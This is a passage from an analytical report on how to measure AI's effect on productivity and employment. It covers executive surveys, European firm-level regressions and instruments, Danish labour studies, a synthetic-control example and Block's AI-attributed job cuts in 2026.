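The lab's evidence on speed was an internal index of its models' capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. The new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, but the lab attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

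In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement process runs on its own.

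The two accounts may be about different models. The October report came out with the first of the four models, and AI may have contributed more to the other three. But five weeks is a short time for such a change, and the lab had probably begun work on the later models before October. The accounts may also use different measures, since a lab can release models more often without doing research any faster.

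A steady index also does not rule out a contribution from AI, because progress might have slowed without it if each advance is harder than the last. Neither account is disinterested. Significant acceleration would be a warning sign in a safety report and might require stronger safeguards, while a chief executive talking to a newspaper has reason to make the lab's methods sound powerful. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for AI's contribution. To produce one, the lab could compare similar research projects with and without its newest AI tools, holding computing power constant, although its researchers might be as reluctant as METR's developers to work without AI.

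### What finance chiefs report

Most companies have neither a capability index nor a log of every code change, so economists ask their managers. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Half of the executives' firms had 118 employees or fewer, and 59% of the firms had invested in AI in 2025.

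The executives stated how much AI had changed output per worker at their firm. Separately, they stated how much it had changed revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues used the second set of answers to calculate the gain in productivity that those changes would imply:

Implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 3% and reduced its staff by 1%, the implied gain is about 4%.

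| Average gain in labour productivity from AI | Reported directly | Implied by revenue and jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026, expected | 3.0% | 1.8% |

For 2025, the executives reported an average gain in output per worker three times as large as the 0.6% implied by their own answers about revenue and jobs. Nearly all of the implied gain came from additional revenue, because on average they saw almost no effect on employment. Both averages reflect gains at a minority of firms. At least half of the executives reported no gain, and the implied gain was zero or negative for at least three-quarters of firms.

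Baslandze and colleagues call this a gap between "perceived" and "measured" productivity, but the lower figure did not come from company accounts. An executive who says that AI raised revenue by 3% is guessing what revenue would have been without it. The survey therefore shows that executives hold two inconsistent beliefs, either of which could be wrong.

### Why the two figures differ

Baslandze and colleagues think the most likely reason is that revenue takes time to catch up. A firm that works faster this year may win more customers next year. In all four sectors they studied, the gain reported for 2025 was about equal to the implied gain expected for 2026, which is what a one-year delay would produce.

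But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same people. An executive who is sure that AI is working, but sees no extra revenue yet, will naturally expect it next year. These executives have a good record of predicting their firms' total sales growth a year ahead, which is some reason to trust them, but they could do that without knowing how much AI contributes. Asking the same firms about 2026 after the year ends would be a better test. If the implied gain for that year is still near 0.6%, a delay of one year cannot explain the gap.

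Among firms that had invested in AI, those that mainly wanted more efficient production reported gains 1.1 percentage points higher in 2025 than other investors did, but their implied gains were no higher. Firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better had implied gains 0.8 points higher, but their reported gains were no different. Efficiency may take longer than better marketing to raise revenue. It is equally possible that executives who bought AI for efficiency believe they got it whether or not they did.

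A second suggestion is that AI improves quality in ways that revenue does not yet capture. That could remain true for a long time if competition stops firms from charging more for better work. Error rates and complaints would be better evidence of such gains than revenue.

Baslandze and colleagues also suggest that executives think of productivity more broadly than revenue per worker, including smoother workflows and faster tasks. If so, part of the gap between believed and measured gains comes from different definitions of productivity, since faster tasks do not always raise output per worker.

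The answer options may add to the gap. Executives chose from ranges, and Baslandze and colleagues used the middle of each range. An executive who thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.2% and revenue by 0.8% would have chosen "1 to 5%" for the first and "little to no change" for the second. These answers would count as 3% and zero, a difference of three points instead of 0.4. Baslandze and colleagues still found a gap when they repeated the calculation with the top and bottom of each range, but even at the bottom, this executive's answers would differ by one point.

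Executives may have reported gains out of simple optimism, which Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of surveys. Firms that invested in AI reported larger gains than those that did not, but among the firms that invested, those that spent more did not report significantly larger gains in 2025. This would be expected if executives who had bought AI simply assumed it was helping. But spending is also a poor guide to how well a firm uses AI, especially when a cheap subscription can handle most of the work, so the spending data do not settle whether optimism explains the reported gains.

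### Nine in ten executives see no effect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey from the same months, gives a more sober picture. It covers senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The researchers worked with central banks in the first three countries and a university in Australia. In the American and British surveys, staff confirm the executives' identities and do not pay them, which matters because impostors can make up most of the respondents in paid online surveys of this kind. Executives also have less reason to impress when answering a central bank than on an earnings call.

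Of these firms, 69% used AI, most commonly to write text. Yet more than 90% of executives saw no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity. The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. If none of those firms saw an effect on productivity, about 16% of the firms that use AI did.

Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, which may explain why so few executives saw a gain. In the finance chiefs' survey, at least a quarter reported higher output per worker from AI in 2025 alone. The implied gains in that survey, which also depend on revenue, were positive at no more than a quarter of firms, closer to what Yotzov and colleagues found. Executives may see AI speeding up work but answer more cautiously when a question makes them think of sales. The surveys also cover different countries and kinds of firm, so the wording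 probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These forecasts are roughly consistent, since 0.8% more output from 0.7% fewer people is a gain of about 1.5% per person. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, 2.25% over the three years, or about 0.7% a year. The American finance chiefs, surveyed at about the same time, expected a gain of 1.8% to 3.0% in 2026 alone, depending on which of their answers one uses. Their annual figure is two to four times that of the other American executives.

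Most of the executives who expect these gains had not yet seen any. Their expectations may still be right, because AI has improved quickly and many firms adopted it only recently. But their staff do not share all of them. American employees who answered the same questions thought AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the three years.

### Errors in both directions

Executives can also miss real gains. In a firm of 200 people, a productivity gain of 0.5% equals the work of one more person. No finance chief would notice it among price changes, sick leave and new customers, and most would honestly answer "no effect". But if every firm in a country had such a gain, economists would consider it large.

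Workers may also hide gains from their managers. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so they may have a poor idea of what it does for people who use it all day.

Behaviour is sometimes better evidence than opinion. METR's developers turned down $50 an hour because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, so they clearly valued it. But they may have valued it more for making work easier than for saving time, and the first trial showed that people can confuse the two.

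Self-reports are most reliable on matters the respondent can observe, such as whether a firm pays for AI or has cut a job because of it. They can also show a trend if researchers keep asking the same question and people's errors stay about the same. Even mistaken expectations affect what firms do, because an executive who expects AI to replace clerks may stop hiring them now.

They are much weaker evidence of how large a gain is. In early 2026, technical workers told METR that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable, according to a chart reproduced in the VibecodedThis article *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*. The error from the 2025 trial can't be used to correct that figure, because it came from 16 people using older tools and concerned time rather than value. To find out how far off its own staff are, a company could ask them to estimate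 the time AI saves, then time a random sample of their tasks with and without it. The sample would have to include the tasks they least want to do without AI.

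## European firms: estimating AI's effect on productivity across companies

Economists can compare the accounts of firms that use AI with those of firms that do not, rather than rely on executives' opinions. One widely reported estimate for Europe, from Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, is that using AI raises labour productivity by 4% without reducing jobs. They used the adoption rates of similar American firms to separate AI's effect from other differences between companies. They work at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm.

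### Which firms count as adopters

The investment bank surveys about 12,000 non-financial firms in the EU and 800 in the United States every year. The economists matched the answers to the firms' accounts. Their comparison covers five years, according to *Economically significant* on the German news site heise.

A firm counts as an adopter if it uses "big data analytics and AI". A supermarket chain that forecasts demand with ten-year-old software could qualify, and so could a law firm that drafts contracts with a chatbot. The paper appeared in January 2026, so at least two of the five years largely predate ChatGPT. The 4% estimate therefore partly reflects older kinds of AI.

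The share of firms counted as using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Europe's position in the global AI landscape* (Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, 2026) reports that 46% of EU firms and 40% of US firms used big data analytics and AI in the same bank's survey for 2025. A US Census Bureau survey put the American figure at 18% in December 2025. Differences in how the surveys weight large firms may explain part of the gap. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

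Aldasoro and colleagues found that 45% of firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with 10 to 49. Large firms also tend to be more productive whether or not they use AI.

### How selection inflates the gap

*Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (2023) found that British firms using AI had 35% higher labour productivity than other firms, but warned that selection bias inflates this figure.

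Suppose AI raises value added per worker by 4% at every firm that uses it. Of 100 firms, half are well run and produce $120,000 per worker without AI, while the other half are ordinary and produce $80,000.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms | 30 | 20 |
| Ordinary firms | 10 | 40 |
| Average per worker if nobody used AI | $110,000 | $93,300 |
| Average per worker when adopters use AI | $114,400 | $93,300 |

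The adopters are 23% ahead, but they would have been 18% ahead without AI. Economists usually try to remove this head start with a regression such as:

ln(yᵢₜ) = β × AIᵢₜ + αᵢ + λₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is value added per worker at firm i in year t. Because the regression uses its logarithm, a β of 0.04 means a gain of about 4%, and the British study's 0.3 means 35%.
- AIᵢₜ is 1 if the firm uses AI that year and 0 if it does not.
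- αᵢ is the firm effect. It absorbs everything about the firm that stays the same, such as its location or a lasting difference in management.
- λₜ is the year effect, which absorbs anything that hits all firms equally, such as a recession.
- Xᵢₜ stands for controls that change over time, such as the firm's debt, and γ measures their influence.
- εᵢₜ is everything else.

With firm effects, the regression compares each firm with itself over time. In the example, productivity rises 4% at adopters and does not rise at other firms, so β is correct. The British study could not include firm effects because it recorded AI use only once per firm, so they would have absorbed the differences in AI use between firms.

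Like the support-desk study, this method assumes parallel trends, so it overstates AI's effect if adopters were already improving faster. A firm may also replace its managers in the same year it adopts AI, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

Revoltella and colleagues, three of the six economists behind the 4% estimate, used firm effects to study total factor productivity from 2019 to 2025. Adopting big data analytics and AI was associated with higher productivity, while adopting other digital technologies was not. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, October 2026) also reported a positive link, using a fixed-effects regression. Its publisher, Eurochambres, represents chambers of commerce and wants more firms to adopt AI, though the organization's president calls the result an association.

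In a simple comparison, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that companies with deeper AI adoption did not always have higher revenue per employee. All of those companies are large, so differences in size favour adopters less than they would in a sample that includes small firms.

### Adoption among American peers as an instrument

Aldasoro and colleagues controlled for country, sector, year and firms' finances, but hidden differences in firm quality could remain. So they looked for an instrumental variable, meaning one that would affect European firms' productivity only by changing whether they used AI.

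The researchers matched each European firm with American firms of the same size in the same sector, with similar investment, innovation, financing and management practices. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI as an instrument for the European firm's own AI use. If most American firms of a certain kind use AI, the technology probably suits that kind of business. A European subsidy or a boom in one European country is unlikely to explain the American firms' choices.

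The simplest version of the calculation splits European firms into those whose American peers use AI a lot (H) and those whose peers use it little (L):

Effect = (Y_H − Y_L) / (P_H − P_L)

Y is average productivity after controls, and P is the share of European firms using AI. Suppose 40% of firms in one group and 30% in another use AI, and the first group is 0.4% more productive. If AI is the only reason for that difference, a ten-percentage-point gap in adoption produces a 0.4% gap in average productivity, so adopting AI raises a firm's productivity by 4%.

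This method works only if American adoption predicts European adoption, though the two rates need not be equal. The small American sample makes the prediction less precise. For example, if a European firm has 20 American peers and 40% of them use AI, that rate has a typical sampling error of 11 percentage points.

American adoption must also be unrelated to European productivity except through AI use in Europe. This condition is harder to defend, because innovative European firms are matched with innovative American peers and may be more productive for reasons unrelated to AI. If such reasons made the first group another 0.4% more productive, the total difference would be 0.8% and the estimate would double to 8%. Dividing by a ten-point difference in adoption multiplies any error in the productivity comparison by ten.

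Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* quotes the economists' defence that American firms face different regulations and institutions, and that the matched firms are "virtually identical" in their main measured characteristics. The close match shows that the firms are similar, but those characteristics could still affect productivity directly. Controlling for them helps, but the more completely the controls capture them, the less independent variation remains in the American adoption rate.

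Worldwide events could also violate the condition. The pandemic pushed retailers on both continents online, which may have led American retailers to adopt AI and European retailers to sell more per worker. Competition could bias the estimate the other way if American firms used AI to take customers from their European competitors.

A placebo test could check whether American adoption in 2023 is associated with European productivity in 2012, when few firms used AI. If it is, the instrument is picking up something other than AI's effect. Without such a test, the 4% estimate is better evidence than a raw productivity gap but much weaker than a randomised experiment, and most of the likely errors would make it too high.

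Two papers from late 2026 use other sources of variation. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) compares firms by the share of their pre-ChatGPT payroll that went to occupations whose work generative AI can do. It acknowledges that this exposure could affect productivity in other ways, such as through a post-pandemic shift in demand for digital services. It calculates the gain per adopter only where adoption clearly rises with exposure, which avoids dividing by a number close to zero.

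*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the timing of firms' procurement cycles as an instrument for AI adoption. A firm due to renew its software contracts in March may get an AI coding tool sooner than one whose contracts run until December, and the renewal date probably has little to do with how well either firm is run. This seems a more convincing instrument than the choices of similar firms, but the paper measures hiring rather than productivity. It found that adopters' demand for labour shifted from entry-level programmers towards experienced staff. According to the paper, adopters may also grow by taking business from competitors, in which case adding up individual firms' gains would overstate the gain to the market.

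### What the 4% includes

The 4% is a difference in the level of productivity, not an extra 4% every year. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes it to capital deepening, which means more equipment, software and other capital per worker. If capital makes up 30% of a firm's costs, capital per worker would have to rise by about 14% for that alone to raise output per worker by 4%. A firm that invests this heavily has probably bought more than AI, so some of the gain may come from its other purchases. The owners also have to pay for the capital, so profit rises by less than output.

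The evidence conflicts on whether capital deepening explains the whole gain from AI. Revoltella and colleagues found that total factor productivity rose, which should not happen if capital deepening explains the whole gain, because the measure already accounts for additional capital. In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues infer from American finance chiefs' answers that capital deepening accounts for only about 15% of AI's gains, because most firms rent their AI through subscriptions.

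Medium and large firms gained most. They can spread the cost of data systems and specialists over more sales, and they can afford the investments that seem to make AI more useful. According to Slashdot's summary, spending an extra percentage point on training "amplified" AI's effect by 5.9%. It is unclear whether this means 5.9%, which would add less than a quarter of a percentage point to a 4% gain, or 5.9 percentage points, which would more than double it. Either way, firms that train their staff may also be better managed in other ways, which could explain some of the difference.

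Aldasoro and colleagues found that adopting AI had no short-run effect on the number of employees, and that adopters paid higher wages, possibly because they shared their gains with workers or because firms using AI hire more highly qualified people.

### Losses before gains

AI seems to have lowered productivity in American factories at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of manufacturers, conducted with the Census Bureau, about 2017 and 2021. Factories that used AI in production became less productive and less profitable in the short run, but early adopters later grew faster on average. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because performance, plotted over time, dips before it rises.

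Suppose a factory's output per worker would stay at 100 without AI, and follows this path with it.

| Year after adoption | Output per worker | Total gain or loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | −5 |
| 2 | 97 | −8 |
| 3 | 102 | −6 |
| 4 | 108 | +2 |

The AI would look like a failure in a study that ended after two years, while a study of only the fourth year would show an 8% gain. The factory does not make up its early losses until the fourth year, even excluding the cost of the AI.

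Some of the dip could be measurement error. Staff who spend months cleaning data and redesigning the production line are building something of lasting value, but the accounts show only their wages. McElheran and colleagues argue that real disruption also played a part. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. Adopters had more half-finished goods in stock, bought more robots and shed workers.

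The later gains apply to firms that survived the dip. If ten equal factories adopt AI, two close and the other eight raise output by 10%, a study of the survivors would report a 10% gain, although total output from the original ten fell by 12%.

Managers can also excuse any disappointing result by calling it the bottom of the J-curve. Investors can ask them to state in advance when they expect the gains and what the early costs will be.

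In Ireland, by contrast, Siedschlag and Duran (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* that the average productivity gain from AI was small, arrived late and did not last. Firms that used AI for marketing, administration or computer security had larger and more lasting gains. Those results are less certain than the average, because a study that examines many uses of AI is likely to find some apparent gains by chance.

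### Two results from Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard linked Denmark's official monthly records of pay and employment to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful. They found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Light use alone does not explain this result, because *Large Language Models Small Labor Market Effects* also reports no significant effect for heavy users, workplaces that had invested substantially, or workers who said they had gained a lot.

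This is compatible with a 4% productivity gain but harder to reconcile with higher wages at AI adopters. The Danish study rules out an effect of more than 2% on earnings, so much of the European wage gap may arise because adopters employ different kinds of workers than other firms do.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, September 2026) reported a much larger change in jobs. It measured how far employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 fell below its earlier trend, then compared that shortfall with the one at non-adopters. Adopters were 6% further below trend after two years and 11% further by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying anyone off.

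The result depends on how well past growth predicts future growth. A firm with 50 employees that has been growing by 10% a year would reach about 60 after two years if that trend continued. If its growth would have slowed to 5% anyway, as often happens to fast-growing small firms, it will have 55 employees and be 9% below trend even if AI had no effect. Comparing adopters with non-adopters removes this error only if both groups would have slowed by the same amount. But among adopters, employment fell 25% below trend in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% below elsewhere. A general slowdown would not easily explain that difference.

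The two Danish studies can both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, and the gap in the newer study was still widening a year later. Small firms also employ too few people for their hiring to show up clearly in wider averages, and Bonin and colleagues found little effect on employment across the economy. Their result does not show that adopters became more productive, because a firm that hires less may be doing the same work with fewer people or doing less work.

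### Why the results differ

Older studies mostly linked AI to growth. Babina and colleagues (2024) measured American companies' AI investment in the 2010s by the AI specialists they employed. Companies that hired more AI specialists grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Sales and jobs rose by similar proportions, so sales per worker changed little. Those companies were building their own AI, often to sell, so their experience is a poor guide to what a firm that buys chatbot subscriptions today can expect.

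In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) looked for a change in company performance after ChatGPT's launch. They searched the earnings calls of 13,331 listed companies from 2010 to 2025 and counted a company as an adopter once it described using AI in two consecutive quarters. They paired 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that had not met this threshold. Before the last quarter of 2022, adopters' revenue per employee grew 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than their pairs'. From then on it grew 1.6 points faster, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 3.3. Employment growth slowed by 0.7 points.

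The change could be an upturn after earlier investment, or newer AI could be more useful. Rice and Guerrini also caution that a company may start talking about AI just as it begins a restructuring planned for other reasons.

| Study | Who counts as an adopter | Period | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU firms that report using big data analytics and AI | Five years, partly before ChatGPT | Labour productivity | 4% higher |
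| McElheran and colleagues | US factories with industrial AI | 2017 and 2021 | Productivity and profit | Lower at first, then faster growth among survivors |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and workplaces using chatbots | To December 2024 | Pay and hours | No effect above 2% |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 | To late 2025 | Employment | 11% below path, relative to non-adopters |
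| Rice and Guerrini | Listed firms that describe AI use on calls | 2010–2025 | Growth in revenue per employee | Slower before ChatGPT, probably faster since |

These studies do not measure the same thing, so averaging their results would not give a better estimate of "AI's effect". A robot-guidance system in a 2017 factory and a chatbot in a 2024 marketing department have little in common except that both are called AI. The estimates also depend on how researchers identify adopters. If many firms in the comparison group use AI without reporting it, the two groups become more alike and the estimated effect shrinks.

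None of these results reflects much use of the most recent models. The small effects so far are consistent with evidence from the American economy as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent rise in productivity growth comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI.

### Higher output or higher prices

Price rises can be mistaken for productivity gains in studies of many firms, as they can at Calder. Economists usually correct for them with an average price index for the industry, which works only if the firm's own prices move with the average. Suppose prices in an industry rise by 3%, and two firms in it adopt AI.

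| | Firm that charges more | Firm that passes on savings |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per worker | +8% | +3% |
| The firm's own prices | +8% | −2% |
| True output per worker | No change | +5% |
| Output per worker using industry prices | +5% | No change |

The study would count the first firm's price rise as a productivity gain from AI and miss the second firm's real gain. AI could cause either error, by helping a firm find out how much each customer will pay or by lowering its costs enough for it to cut prices. The year effect in a regression doesn't correct these errors, because it removes only the inflation that all firms share.

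This problem may affect the European estimates, because European prices rose unusually fast in 2022 and 2023, and at very different rates across firms. Revoltella and colleagues measure output by turnover (sales revenue). They estimate that adoption added 0.34 percentage points to average productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, or about 12% of the total. Those figures imply total growth of about 2.8%. That would be modest over six years, but if it is an annual rate, it is high enough to suggest some inflation is included.

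An analyst studying one company should count what it sells wherever possible, in tonnes, passengers or customs declarations.

### Testing a single company's claim

An average across thousands of firms cannot show what AI did for one of them. An outside analyst can instead build a synthetic control, which is a weighted blend of similar companies that tracked the firm closely before it adopted AI. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate how much terrorism had cost the Basque economy. The estimated effect is:

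Effect = Y − (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₙYₙ)

Y is the company's result after adoption, and Y₁ to Yₙ are the peers' results in the same year. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one and cannot be negative. The analyst chooses them so that the weighted average of the peers matches the company's past as closely as possible.

Calder, the invented customs company, raised its revenue from $10 million to $11.2 million in its first year with AI. Suppose an analyst has ten years of accounts for Calder and three peers without AI. The table shows the last four years, in millions of dollars.

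| | Weight | Three years ago | Two years ago | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer A | 50% | 10.8 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| Peer B | 30% | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Peer C | 20% | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Synthetic Calder | | 8.62 | 9.09 | 9.98 | 11.0 |
| Real Calder | | 8.6 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

The synthetic Calder reaches $11 million this year, so the estimated effect of AI is $200,000. The close fit in earlier years makes this look precise, but the analyst chose the weights to produce that fit. A fairer test is to hide a year from before the AI arrived, choose the weights using only the years before it, and predict the hidden year. Calder had no AI then, so any difference between its real and predicted revenue is an error in the method. Repeating this for five years might give:

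| Year predicted | Real revenue compared with prediction |
|---|---|
| Five years ago | −3% |
| Four years ago | +4% |
| Three years ago | +1% |
| Two years ago | −5% |
| Last year | +2% |

If this year's error is also between −5% and +4%, Calder would have earned between $10.45 million and $11.44 million without AI. The analyst should therefore report that AI changed revenue by between −$240,000 and +$750,000. This range may still be too narrow, because if all six errors come from the same source, the newest has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the previous five.

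The true effect at Calder was $218,000, or 2% of revenue. The method's typical error is 3.3%, or about $360,000, so it cannot distinguish an effect of that size from the effects of new contracts, lost customers and price changes. Averaging across firms reduces the error. If the firms' errors are unrelated, the margin of error (two typical errors) would fall to about 2% with 11 similar firms and to less than 0.7% with 100. A study of thousands of firms may therefore detect a gain that is not visible in one firm's accounts. Even with 1,296 pairs, though, Rice and Guerrini's estimate for revenue per employee had a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points.

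The analyst can also treat each peer as if it had adopted AI this year and calculate its "effect" in the same way. If Calder had 19 peers and its gap were the eighth largest of the 20, there would be little reason to credit AI. With three peers, the analyst can learn almost nothing from this test.

Past data cannot correct for an event that affects only Calder this year. Calder gained the customers of a rival that closed, and its peers did not, so the method would count that revenue as an effect of AI. The peers must also not use AI, and such firms are increasingly hard to find because most firms use some. If the peers have gained from AI too, the estimate measures only how much more Calder gained.

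The method works better for large effects and for measures closer to the task. If Calder claimed that AI had raised its revenue by 30%, an error of a few percentage points would not matter much. For a smaller claim, the analyst could ask for monthly declarations per clerk at Calder and a few peers. That figure does not depend on prices, and it gives 12 observations a year instead of one.

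## Block: job cuts attributed to AI

On 26 February 2026 Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs, and gave AI as the reason. Block had working AI tools and did make the cuts. The dispute is over whether the tools made those employees unnecessary or managers used AI to explain cuts they wanted anyway.

### What Block announced

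In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote, "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," and said a "significantly smaller team" using Block's tools "can do more and do it better". Fortune (2026) reported that in a public post the same day he credited the tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams", which makes the reorganisation a second cause.

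Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning, according to Kurtenbach (2026) of the Associated Press. That was unusual, since Ma and colleagues found that share prices barely move on average when companies announce AI-related layoffs. But Block had also raised its profit forecast, and now expected adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring and some other costs, to grow 54% in 2026. A smaller payroll raises profit whether or not AI does the work, so investors could welcome the cut without believing Block's explanation that AI made it possible.

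### Redundant work or redundant staff

The case that AI explains the job cuts is based on tools the company was already using. Block began developing Goose, an AI agent that writes code, drafts emails and automates routine work, in early 2024. Finance chief Amrita Ahuja told Fortune that by March 2026 the company had been using Goose for about 18 months. On the February earnings call, she said that engineers were each shipping over 40% more code than in September. Block was not short of business either, as growth in gross profit (revenue less the direct costs of sales) had risen from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 24% in the fourth.

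The case that overhiring explains the cuts rests on Block's history. It employed 13,000 people by late 2023, when Dorsey admitted that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue", according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Block then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) describes a restructuring under way since 2024, while the share price lagged.

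*Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a much smaller round of cuts less than three weeks before the announcement. AI tools cannot have improved enough in that time to explain the increase from 10% to 40%, though managers may have been planning the larger cut for months.

Ahuja rejects the overhiring explanation. "I don't think this is about bloat," she told Estrada (2026), in *Why Block’s COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*. She pointed out that gross profit per employee was about $500,000 in 2019 and barely changed as the workforce grew to around 13,000. Gross profit therefore kept pace with hiring, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. But a payments company can usually handle more payments without hiring in proportion, so a flat ratio is also consistent with surplus staff.

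Dorsey has also blamed a chain of command that slowed the flow of information, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). AI might take over some of the work of passing information between teams, but companies removed layers of management long before they had AI. All three explanations could be partly true, since different employees may have lost their jobs for different reasons.

### Why revenue per employee cannot decide

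Suppose a company with $10 billion in revenue cuts its staff from 10,000 to 6,000. If revenue stays flat, revenue per employee rises from $1.0 million to $1.67 million, whatever the reason for the cut.

| What happened to the work of the 4,000 | Revenue per employee | Revenue per worker, including contractors |
|---|---|---|
| AI does it | $1.67m | $1.67m |
| There was too little of it to begin with | $1.67m | $1.67m |
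| An outside firm does it with 4,000 contractors | $1.67m | $1.0m |
| Nobody does it, and customers have yet to notice | $1.67m | $1.67m |

Counting contractors as well as employees reveals outsourcing, which also makes Klarna's revenue per employee a poor guide to its savings. The count does not help distinguish the other three rows from one another.

Revenue per employee is an especially poor measure of productivity at Block. About $8.5 billion of its $24.2 billion in 2025 revenue came from its bitcoin business, which produced only about $0.4 billion of gross profit. If customers buy less bitcoin, revenue per employee can fall sharply even if employees are just as productive.

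Gross profit per employee avoids that problem, and Block expected it to double from $1 million in 2025 to about $2 million in 2026. Estrada's article attributes the expected doubling to AI, while noting that other factors can play a part. Most of the increase comes from having fewer employees. If Block had kept 10,000 employees and earned the $12.2 billion of gross profit it forecast in February, the ratio would be only $1.22 million, compared with about $2 million for 6,000 employees. Dividing a full year's gross profit by the number of people left at the end also attributes to them work done by colleagues who left in the spring.

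Lending also raises gross profit per employee. Block records loan losses as an operating expense, below gross profit, so a lending boom increases the ratio before anyone knows how many borrowers will repay.

### What happened after the cuts

Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that gross profit rose 27% in the first quarter of 2026, although the company made an operating loss of $172 million. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reports that gross profit rose 22% to about $3.2 billion in the third quarter and that Block raised its full-year forecast again. Gross profit had grown 24% in the last quarter before the cut, so the cut had no visible effect on growth.

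Adjusted operating income grew much faster in the third quarter, rising 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending, but the smaller payroll probably contributed a good deal. Block expects the restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or a little over $200 million a quarter. If savings had reached that rate by the third quarter, they would equal nearly half of the $443 million increase.

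Block's spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million. *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒, interprets the fall as a sign that AI was doing the work of departing staff. But spending would have fallen just as much if those staff had had little to do.

By Block's own measure, each engineer was making, on average, over 2.5 times as many changes to live code by mid-April as in January. But Block cut jobs between those dates, and that alone could raise the average. Suppose five engineers make ten changes a month each and five others, who mostly plan and review, make two. If the company lays off the second group, the average rises from six to ten, even though nobody is working faster.

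Block also reported that its rate of incidents, meaning faults after a code change, was over 40% lower in the first quarter than in the previous one. It credited a broader focus on reliability as well as AI. Total incidents can rise even when the rate per change falls. For example, a company that makes 2.5 times as many changes at a 40% lower rate has 50% more incidents.

Block does not appear to have published a count of people it has rehired. In November it cut more jobs in customer operations, risk operations and a team that produces training and other content. Baller Alert, relaying a Business Insider report, quotes an internal message that mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI. Dorsey had argued in February for one large cut because repeated rounds are "destructive to morale". The new cuts suggest that Block does not think it has too few staff, at least in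 those teams. They do not show whether Block could cut the jobs because of better tools or was looking for further savings.

### How a cut comes to be counted as AI

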